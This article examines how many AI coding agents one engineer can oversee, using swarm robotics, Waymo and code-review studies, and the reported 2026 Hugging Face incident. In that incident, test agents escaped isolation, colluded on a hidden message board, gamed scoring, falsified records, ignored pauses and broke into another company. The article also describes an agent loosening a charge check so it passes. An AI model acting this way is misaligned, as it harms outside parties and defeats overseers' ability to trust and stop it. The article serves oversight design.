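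The engineer should therefore not always answer requests in order of arrival. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for dividing a few human helpers among 100 simulated robots. After an initial training period, the paper's own rule gives priority to robots that can't continue, then to those whose software is most uncertain, then to those most likely to get stuck. It also keeps each helper with a robot for a minimum time to prevent constant switching. With this rule, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human help as it did with the comparison rules.

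That figure is the best case. The robots also learned from the corrections, which coding agents will do only if someone puts the answer where they can all read it. The order of priority is still a useful model. In the migration, the supervisor should deal first with faults that are reaching customers, then with agents whose work is holding up others.

### Commanding agents singly, in groups or by hand

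In fan-out, each agent is a separate demand on the supervisor. Taranta and colleagues explain that effort then grows in proportion to the number of agents, so 12 agents take four times as much effort as three. Effort grows faster than that when the supervisor has to coordinate the agents by hand. In their example, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator must keep switching between them because moving one vehicle turns the box and leaves the other out of position.

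The engineer would have a similar problem with two agents that each need the other's invoice format. In the worst case, every pair of agents might need a decision from the engineer. Three agents form three pairs, while 12 form 66. Most pairs in the migration never affect each other, so the engineer has far fewer decisions to make, but the twelfth agent can still add more work than the third did.

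Commanding agents in groups reduces the supervisor's load, because effort then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of agents. Explaining the new rule about receipts to each agent would take the engineer an hour, at 5 minutes per agent. Adding one entry to the shared picture takes perhaps 10 minutes, including a read-back from two or three agents. Grouping saves little time on exceptions, though. Sixty subscription services can share a rule, but if three fail in different ways, the engineer has to understand each failure separately.

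### One commander and 100 vehicles

The best evidence on commanding groups comes from OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots and tested them on mock missions in towns built for military training. In the final exercise, in November 2021, one user on Taranta's team controlled 174 vehicles.

The other team studied its commanders' workload, and in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the title question with an emphatic yes. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different vehicles in the first 35 minutes, while visitors watched. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. These were sent out over a period and were not necessarily all active at once.

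The commander mostly gave orders to groups. Before the mission, the team had prepared a plan assigning groups of vehicles to survey particular buildings, and the commander launched parts of it with a single command. For a new task, the commander could name particular vehicles, name a group or let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles found their own routes, and when they blocked one another, they usually tried to resolve the problem themselves.

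Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software combined them into a workload estimate every five seconds. The estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", according to the abstract, but didn't stay above it for long. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, counted as overload. On 16 November, the share was 16% while the visitors were there and about 5% afterwards.

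The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on the following day. The number of vehicles can't explain it, because the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles after the wireless network had been failing. The commanders' accounts suggest a better explanation is that they couldn't rely on the system's automation or data. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the system to choose vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. At one point, that commander had to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and the commander described "flying blind".

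The estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model for the visual part of the workload. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, so it probably inflated the physical part. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours every week. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on the orders. The published results cover the commanders' workload but not how many of the vehicles' mistakes they noticed.

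OFFSET shows that one trained person can direct around 100 vehicles when software handles the details and a crew handles the hardware. It is much weaker evidence that one person could judge 100 pieces of finished work.

### What "supervise" meant in each case

An older and much smaller number comes from simulated robots searching an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports Olsen and Wood's finding that a person assigning goals to the robots could use about eight before extra robots brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task. The queue calculation for the migration gives a similar number, but only because of the neglect and interaction times chosen for the example.

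Becker and colleagues ran an online game in which players moved up to 500 simulated robots. Every robot received the same command, so pressing an arrow key pushed the whole swarm in one direction. When players had to push an object through a maze, they were fastest with about 130 robots. In another version, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished sooner than those who saw every robot. This works because no single robot matters in the game, unlike in the migration, where one service that charges people twice matters a great deal.

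Developers who run coding agents settle on far fewer. Eight of the 14 whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions at once, and most worked with two to four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described sending small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Many started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for a single one. A participant with five or six running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". In the later experiment, developers using the ParallelPilot dashboard supervised only about one more agent at their peak than they did without it.

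These numbers come from habit and haven't been tested as limits, but other developers report similar ones. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) puts his own ceiling at three or four sessions. He plans two-hour sessions in which each agent's output should take no more than 30 minutes to review. If the agents needed nothing from him until review, his fan-out would be (120 + 30)/30 = 5. He runs fewer, probably because agents also interrupt him with decisions that can't wait, and each time he has to recall what that agent was doing. He also finds that two agents on new design problems tire him faster than four on well-defined migrations.

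Driverless taxis have a much higher ratio. In February 2026, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* gives the same two numbers, which work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants provide information when a car requests it for a specific situation, such as a blocked lane. They don't drive, and the car's software may use or reject their advice.

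The true ratio is uncertain because some of the 3,000 cars are presumably parked at any given time, and some of the 70 people handle collisions and police instead of routine requests. Waymo also didn't say how often cars ask for help. If each assistant covered 43 cars and each request took one minute, assistants would be constantly busy once each car asked for help every 42 minutes. Cars in service must therefore need help less often than that, or for less time.

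A large team also has an advantage over a lone supervisor if its members can share requests. If two engineers had seven agents each, their agents would wait 8 minutes on average. If they shared all 14 agents and either could answer any request, the wait would fall to about 5.5 minutes, because one engineer would often be free while the other was busy. Sharing requests is easier for a taxi company, whose assistants can presumably judge a blocked lane from what the car shows them. An engineer who hasn't worked on the refund service would need longer than 5 minutes to answer a question about it.

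| Setting | Agents per person | What the person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated search robots (Olsen and Wood) | About 8 before returns diminished | Which goal each robot should pursue |
| One search-and-rescue robot (*Plan or not*) | 1.7 or 2.3, calculated | How to complete a search with a remote robot |
| Online swarm game (Becker and colleagues) | Up to 500 | One direction for all the robots |
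| OFFSET (Adams and colleagues) | 103 deployed, some of them simulated | Which groups should do what, and where |
| Coding sessions (Long and colleagues) | Usually 2 to 4 | What to build, how to answer questions and whether the code was right |
| Waymo (Futurism) | About 43 | What to advise when a car asked |

One supervisor can oversee many agents when one decision covers many of them or when they rarely need a decision, but only a few when the supervisor has to understand each agent's work. The migration falls between these cases. Its services resemble one another and share the same checks, so one engineer should be able to manage more agents than a developer building several unrelated features. But the engineer also has to judge whether each service fulfills its purpose, and neither the swarm commanders nor Waymo's assistants had a comparable task.

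### When output doubles and review does not

In the queue model, a supervisor with too many agents keeps them waiting. A company under pressure to deliver can also shorten or skip the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a business software company where something like this happened.

In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The researchers studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The researchers compared developers' output before and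 after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
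| Reviewed by an AI program | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much careful review one person can do, although a reviewer who writes nothing may still have read the change closely and found no problems.

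Less human review did not produce an obvious rise in failures. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after their AI-written changes went in. Automated review may have caught most of what people used to catch, or these measures may miss the damage. Reversals are a crude measure because developers often fix a fault, such as a wrong name on a bank statement, with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer also rose faster than pull requests as a whole, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

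The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, but human review also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public AI code from 224 organisations. Among developers it classes as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per line of code fell for every group, even on changes with no detected use of AI.

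Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that a growing number of pull requests may be prompting busy reviewers to use AI. Most respondents (79%) used it to understand changes or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved attention. Help with understanding and guidance may shorten each review, but prioritizing pull requests seems to be the more neglected opportunity, since it would direct reviewers' limited attention to the changes that need it.

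These findings also show a weakness in fan-out. A reviewer who approves everything after 30 seconds has a very short interaction time, so according to the formula that person could oversee far more agents. Interaction time is meaningful only if the reviews catch an acceptable share of faults, which the engineer can test by planting errors.

### Setting the number for the migration

The engineer can set a number in about two days of ordinary work:

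1. Run three agents and record when each one needed attention, when the engineer turned to it and when the engineer finished. Read a few logs afterwards for cases where the work had gone wrong before anyone noticed, and count the need from that point.
2. Subtract the time for inspections, breaks and other duties. If three-quarters of the day is left, a 5-minute interaction in effect takes 5/0.75, or 6.7 minutes, and fan-out falls from 7 to 5.5.
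3. Decide how long an agent may wait on average. Ten minutes is reasonable for agents in a sandbox, provided that faults affecting customers go to the front of the queue.
4. Use the queue calculation to find the largest number within that limit. With a 6.7-minute interaction, five agents wait about 7 minutes and six wait about 11, so the limit is five.
5. Start with one fewer, as Osmani recommends, and finish a full batch of 40 services. Add an agent only if the waits stayed within the limit and the engineer found planted errors as reliably as before.
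6. Measure again if the company changes the model or the agents move to a harder type of service.

The engineer would therefore begin with four agents rather than 12. The best way to add more is to reduce how often they need help. If half of all requests repeat a question that the engineer has already answered, putting the answers in the shared picture doubles the neglect time to 60 minutes, and the same 10-minute limit then allows eight agents. Twelve agents would wait about 21 minutes for help, which is tolerable only if they can do other useful work in the meantime. Even then, the engineer would have more half-finished services to keep track of.

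An engineer may be overseeing too many agents even when the calculation allows it. One sign is that adding an agent doesn't increase the number of services finished per day, which suggests that the engineer has become the bottleneck. Another is that reviews get shorter and approvals without comment become more common, even though the services are no simpler. Osmani watches for when he no longer quite knows what is happening in more than one session. The engineer can test for this by covering the screen and trying to say what each agent is doing and what could go wrong with it.

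The length of the working day also matters. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder as the number of active robots increased, particularly in longer sessions. If the engineer catches most planted errors in the morning but misses them after three o'clock, the company can reduce the number of agents for just the afternoon. The engineer could pause two agents after lunch, or give them work that nobody has to check until the next morning.

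When the signs appear, pausing an agent brings the quickest relief. For a lasting fix, Osmani would narrow each agent's task before reducing the number of agents. In the migration, an agent could move only a service's one-off payments, leaving refunds for a separate task. The engineer would then have less to remember at each interruption but more results to check, so the change is worth keeping only if it reduces the total time per service.

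## Overseeing agents that affect one another

Suppose the engineer has put the common answers into the shared picture, waits are short again and all 12 agents are running. Each agent stays within its limit of 100 requests a minute to the payment company's test system. But the company accepts only 1,000 requests a minute from each customer, and at busy times the 12 agents together send 1,200. The test system rejects the excess, so tests fail in services that have nothing wrong with them. Some agents then repeat the failed tests, which adds to the traffic.

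Every agent kept to its limit, so the engineer could read all 12 logs without finding a departure from intent. Ten agents could not have caused the problem, so a smaller trial would not have revealed it either.

### Checks on totals

The engineer could cut each agent's limit to 83 requests a minute, or 996 for all 12. This is safe but wasteful, because when only three agents are testing, they could use only 249 of the 1,000. Sending every request through one program that counts them and holds some back when the total nears 1,000 would be better.

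*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building systems of agents with explicit limits on what the system as a whole may do. A separate layer of software enforces those limits and records how the agents interact with tools and with each other, so enforcement doesn't depend on any agent restraining itself. The evidence so far is a prototype of selected parts of the design, and the layer can control only the traffic that passes through it.

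Letting the agents work out the total among themselves would be less reliable. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments in which each agent in a group held part of the information. The agents could communicate but failed to reason about the combined information. Twelve agents might likewise all post their request rates in the shared picture without any agent adding them up.

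Some of the engineer's own checks also need a limit for all the services combined. The third check lets each service's share of failed payments rise by up to half a percentage point. If the share rose by that much at all 400 services, every service would still pass, but a company with a million payments a month would have 5,000 more failures each month. The engineer could add a limit of a tenth of a percentage point on the rise in the combined failure rate. The combined rate is also easier to measure accurately than each service's rate, because chance variation largely cancels out over so many payments.

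Releases need a joint limit too. If 12 services go live at 14:00 and failed payments rise at 14:10, the engineer can't tell which one caused the rise. Releasing one service every ten minutes would spread a batch of 40 over six and a half hours and make the cause much easier to find.

### Changes that conflict

Two changes can each be safe alone but harmful together. Suppose two services both store the address for a customer's receipts. Agent 2 notices the duplication and has its service stop storing new addresses, because the other service keeps them. Agent 5, which is moving the other service, makes the same change there for the same reason. Each agent tests its change against the old version of the other service, and both tests pass. Once both changes are live, the company stores no receipt address for new customers.

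Checking every pair in a batch of 40 would take 780 tests, but the engineer can start by running all 40 new versions together in the test environment and processing the recorded orders, plus a few new customers. If that fails, they can test each half separately. If both halves pass, the conflict is probably between a service in one half and a service in the other.

The instructions themselves can conflict. Anthropic, which ran experiments on groups of agents in 2026, warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into system-wide failures. One of the experiments, which skybrian quotes in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, reproduced a problem Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had four hours to move the same program to a different programming language. Each had a different target language, and at first none knew about the others.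 In that position, an agent can follow its instructions and still undo someone else's work. The engineer can prevent the simplest conflicts by having a program check, before each batch, that no service has two owners.

*Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a summary of the same work on the forum LessWrong, reports that agents easily launched subordinate agents but didn't treat others as peers with goals of their own. The agents did much better on tasks that split into parallel pieces. That is encouraging for the migration, where most services are separate, though the receipt addresses show that seemingly separate services may still depend on each other.

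### When one cause makes every agent wrong

Suppose that in each round of work, every agent moves one service and gets it wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent is wrong in a given round is

1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215, or about 22%

Now suppose all the errors come from one cause, such as a misleading page in the new library's manual. In 98% of rounds no agent makes a mistake, and in the other 2% all 12 do. The average number of errors per round is the same, but they are concentrated in a few rounds.

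| | Independent errors | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong services per round | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rounds with at least one error | 22% | 2% |
| Wrong services in such a round | Usually 1 | 12 |
| Chance that one random inspection finds an error in such a round | About 9% | 100% |
| Would comparing the agents' work reveal it? | Often, because one differs from the rest | No, because all 12 agree |

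The migration takes about 33 rounds. With independent errors, the engineer should expect about eight bad services and has roughly a 10% chance of 12 or more. With one shared cause, there is a 51% chance of no bad services and a 49% chance of at least 12. An engineer who sees a clean first month can't tell whether the errors are independent or share a cause.

Real errors will be a mixture of shared and independent ones. The 12 agents share a model, instructions, a manual and a set of 1,000 recorded orders, and a fault in any of these could mislead them all. The engineer should therefore let one agent start each new type of service and inspect its result before the others begin. This check takes little effort and can find shared faults, but it will find almost no independent ones, so the engineer still needs the random sample. Using a second model for some services might also expose disagreements,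 although two models can make the same mistake if both rely on the same manual.

### Intent that gets lost in a chain

Intent can also get lost when agents launch other agents. The engineer tells a lead agent that customers must not notice the move. The lead agent tells a second agent that all charges must match. The second tells a third to get the charge comparison to pass, and the third changes the comparison to ignore differences of less than a dollar. Every agent has done roughly what it was told, but the company may now overcharge people by up to 99 cents.

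Small losses add up across handovers. If each handover preserves a requirement 90% of the time, the requirement survives three only 73% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues use a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. Today's agents have a wide zone because they mostly comply unless a request triggers a safety rule, so each agent in a long chain can pass on a slightly wrong instruction. Agents may also be reluctant to challenge a request, whoever it comes from. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous in its context, and then to question it or ask a person.

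Better models won't necessarily do this by themselves. Meiklejohn describes a test in which researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while DeepSeek-V3, by most benchmarks the weaker model, scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. Both models are now old, and the researchers had ordered the agent to be trusting, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents in ordinary use. They do suggest that obedience helps only when the instructions come from the right source.

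In the migration, every agent in a chain should receive its own task and the engineer's original statement of intent, word for word. The engineer can ask for a read-back from the agent at the end of the chain, where the most meaning will have been lost. No agent should be able to give another agent more access than it has itself.

The same caution applies to messages between agents of equal standing. An agent may report facts that others can check, such as that the new library rounds refunds differently, but it shouldn't be able to change another agent's task, relax a limit or grant an approval. A program can log all messages and flag any attempts to do these things. If agents have no reason to communicate, the program only needs to flag any message between them.

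### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

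OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended to isolate each one from the others. About 1,200 found one another through an internal service they all used to install software and turned it into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, which no person directed.

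METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. These agents had found other ways to get the right answers, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues about this scorer in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually check how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

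Checking each agent's outcome would have revealed very little of this. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk, because the results might help the others. If such an agent failed, its score would look the same as that of an agent that failed because its problem was hard.

The agents also shared several causes of error. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents also got their belief about the scorer from the same published paper.

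Even so, copies of one model didn't all behave alike. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. But some agents left the board because they considered the activity unethical, and others objected to particular tactics. Even when a shared cause makes an error very likely, some agents may not make it. A few refusals are a warning worth passing to a person, since an agent that declines to join in may be the first to report what the others are doing.

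Delegation made the group more effective. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

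Agents in the group duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. METR's account may overstate how coordinated they were, because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and suspected these readers of exaggerating.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
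|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the response in July were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to a test whose agents were using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4 and 5 July | The service failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages |
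| 7 July | The repairs were in place | They resumed the tests |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about unusual activity, then files that linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents had a new message board by 8 July, one day after testing resumed. The repair had closed the routes that staff knew about, but the model and the impossible tasks were the same, and the agents still tended to look for one another. The equivalent in the migration would be withdrawing a faulty service and then giving the same agent the same instructions.

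Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. That seems fair, and OpenAI says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. But the warnings were easier to connect afterwards, because each described a local problem, such as one agent's messages or an overloaded service, and different people knew about different warnings. OpenAI's staff needed a shared view of what was happening as much as the agents did.

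Checking the agents' combined activity could have helped. In the first three hours of the main board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, when isolated agents should have posted none. The combined traffic of many agents also caused the service to fail on 4 July. A count at that one service would have missed the files that agents exchanged elsewhere.

Almost everything known about what staff saw comes from OpenAI. METR agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards, its investigation or its planned changes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

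### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and building a way to halt all tests of one type at once.

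The most important part of the new rule is its default, which is to stop the test unless staff find a reason to let it continue. On 27 June, they had to find a reason to stop it. The engineer could adopt the same rule for the migration, so that releases pause if nobody explains a rise in failed payments within ten minutes.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the two steps together could take an hour. At the average rate of the board's first three hours, agents would exchange about 400 messages in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

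OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible. An engineer can do something similar without retraining the models, by telling agents that "I could not move this service, and here is why" is an acceptable result.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the incident isn't an independent test of those monitors, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring techniques. The monitors may be less effective if the next group of agents fails differently.

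Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and the two investigations seem to disagree about these, though they may be describing different records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record show something other than what they had done. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The engineer should store the agents' logs where no agent can write to them.

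### AI supervisors between the engineer and the agents

One person can't watch every message, total and handover, so the engineer might add a layer of three AI supervisors, each in charge of four agents. The supervisors, which are agents themselves, would answer the others' routine questions, look for conflicts in their changes and review their results. The engineer would then deal with three reports instead of 12, and agents would need the engineer less often, which would raise fan-out.

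The danger is that the supervisors may share the agents' blind spots. Suppose 2% of services are wrong and an AI supervisor misses 10% of errors. The share of services that get through wrong is

2% × 10% = 0.2%

Now suppose half of the errors are ones the supervisor can never see, perhaps because it has the same mistaken idea of how refunds work. It still misses 10% of the others, so the share is

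1% + (1% × 10%) = 1.1%

Across 400 services, that means four or five bad ones instead of about one. A second supervisor of the same kind hardly helps. If its misses were independent of the first's, it would cut 0.2% to 0.02%, but with the blind spot it only cuts 1.1% to 1.01%. A different kind of check helps much more. If a second reviewer could detect 80% of the errors that the first can't, and missed a tenth of the errors it could detect, about 0.29% would get through. That reviewer might be an ordinary test program, a model from another developer or someone from customer support.

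If a colleague tests the supervisor by planting only visible errors, the supervisor will appear to miss 10% of errors when it misses 55%.

METR faced this problem in its own investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed other agents. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR had to defer to them substantially. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets.

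The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description. The analysis agent that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how adding a second copy of a reviewer can fail to help.

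METR still considers the method worthwhile, because people could not have read that much material in six days. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about the whole industry. AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

In the migration, agents should report wrong charges, crossed limits and refusals to continue directly to the engineer, not through their AI supervisors. If an agent reports nine out of ten serious problems and its supervisor passes on nine out of ten of those reports, the engineer hears about only 81% of the problems. The engineer's random sample should also still include services that the supervisors approved.

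### Ray's model of supervisors and workers

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses the same kind of economic theory as Holmström to ask how many agents a system's designer should use and how to reward them. An agent that spends effort *e* on a task bears a cost of

½ · *c* · *e*²

where *c* is lower for more efficient agents. Doubling the effort quadruples the cost, so agents need a reward to keep working harder. The designer also has to allow for uncertainty, the agents' dislike of risk and how well the team coordinates.

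Ray first assumes that a mechanical system measures performance, then replaces it with an AI supervisor. The supervisor gets a clearer signal of the team's performance if it puts in more effort. But the supervisor is also self-interested, so the designer has to reward it for monitoring.

The main result is that the best team size depends on conditions but the best rewards don't. If the work becomes more uncertain, for example, the designer should change the number of agents but not their rewards. Earlier theory suggested that rewards should change too. Ray shows that the result still holds with an AI supervisor. Ray also finds that when supervisors and workers differ in skill, it is efficient to match the best supervisors with the best workers.

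These results are mathematical, and Ray leaves testing them on real systems to future research. Ray also acknowledges that the main model treats agents as identical and that its focus on financial incentives may not suit every setting. The model's agents adjust to rewards, much as reinforcement learning systems do. The 12 coding agents receive no rewards, so the advice on rewards doesn't apply to them. The advice to adjust team size fits the migration better, because the engineer can change the number of agents within minutes.

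Applying the matching result to the migration needs more care, because supervision has a different purpose there. Ray's supervisor measures performance so that the designer can reward it, while the engineer's AI supervisors catch errors before release. Suppose a good agent gets 2 services in 100 wrong and a weak one gets 10. Suppose also that a good supervisor catches 95% of errors and a weak one catches 70%.

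| Pairing, with each agent moving 100 services | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Good supervisor with good agent, weak with weak | 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.1 |
| Good supervisor with weak agent, weak with good | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |

Here the engineer should do the opposite of what Ray recommends and pair the good supervisor with the weak agent, which makes more errors to catch. But the engineer would probably give the good agent the riskier services. If an error there did ten times as much harm, Ray's pairing would be better, with 4 units of harm compared with 6.5 for the opposite pairing. The engineer should put the best supervisor wherever the expected harm is greatest, which in the migration probably means the large subscription services, whichever agent is moving them.
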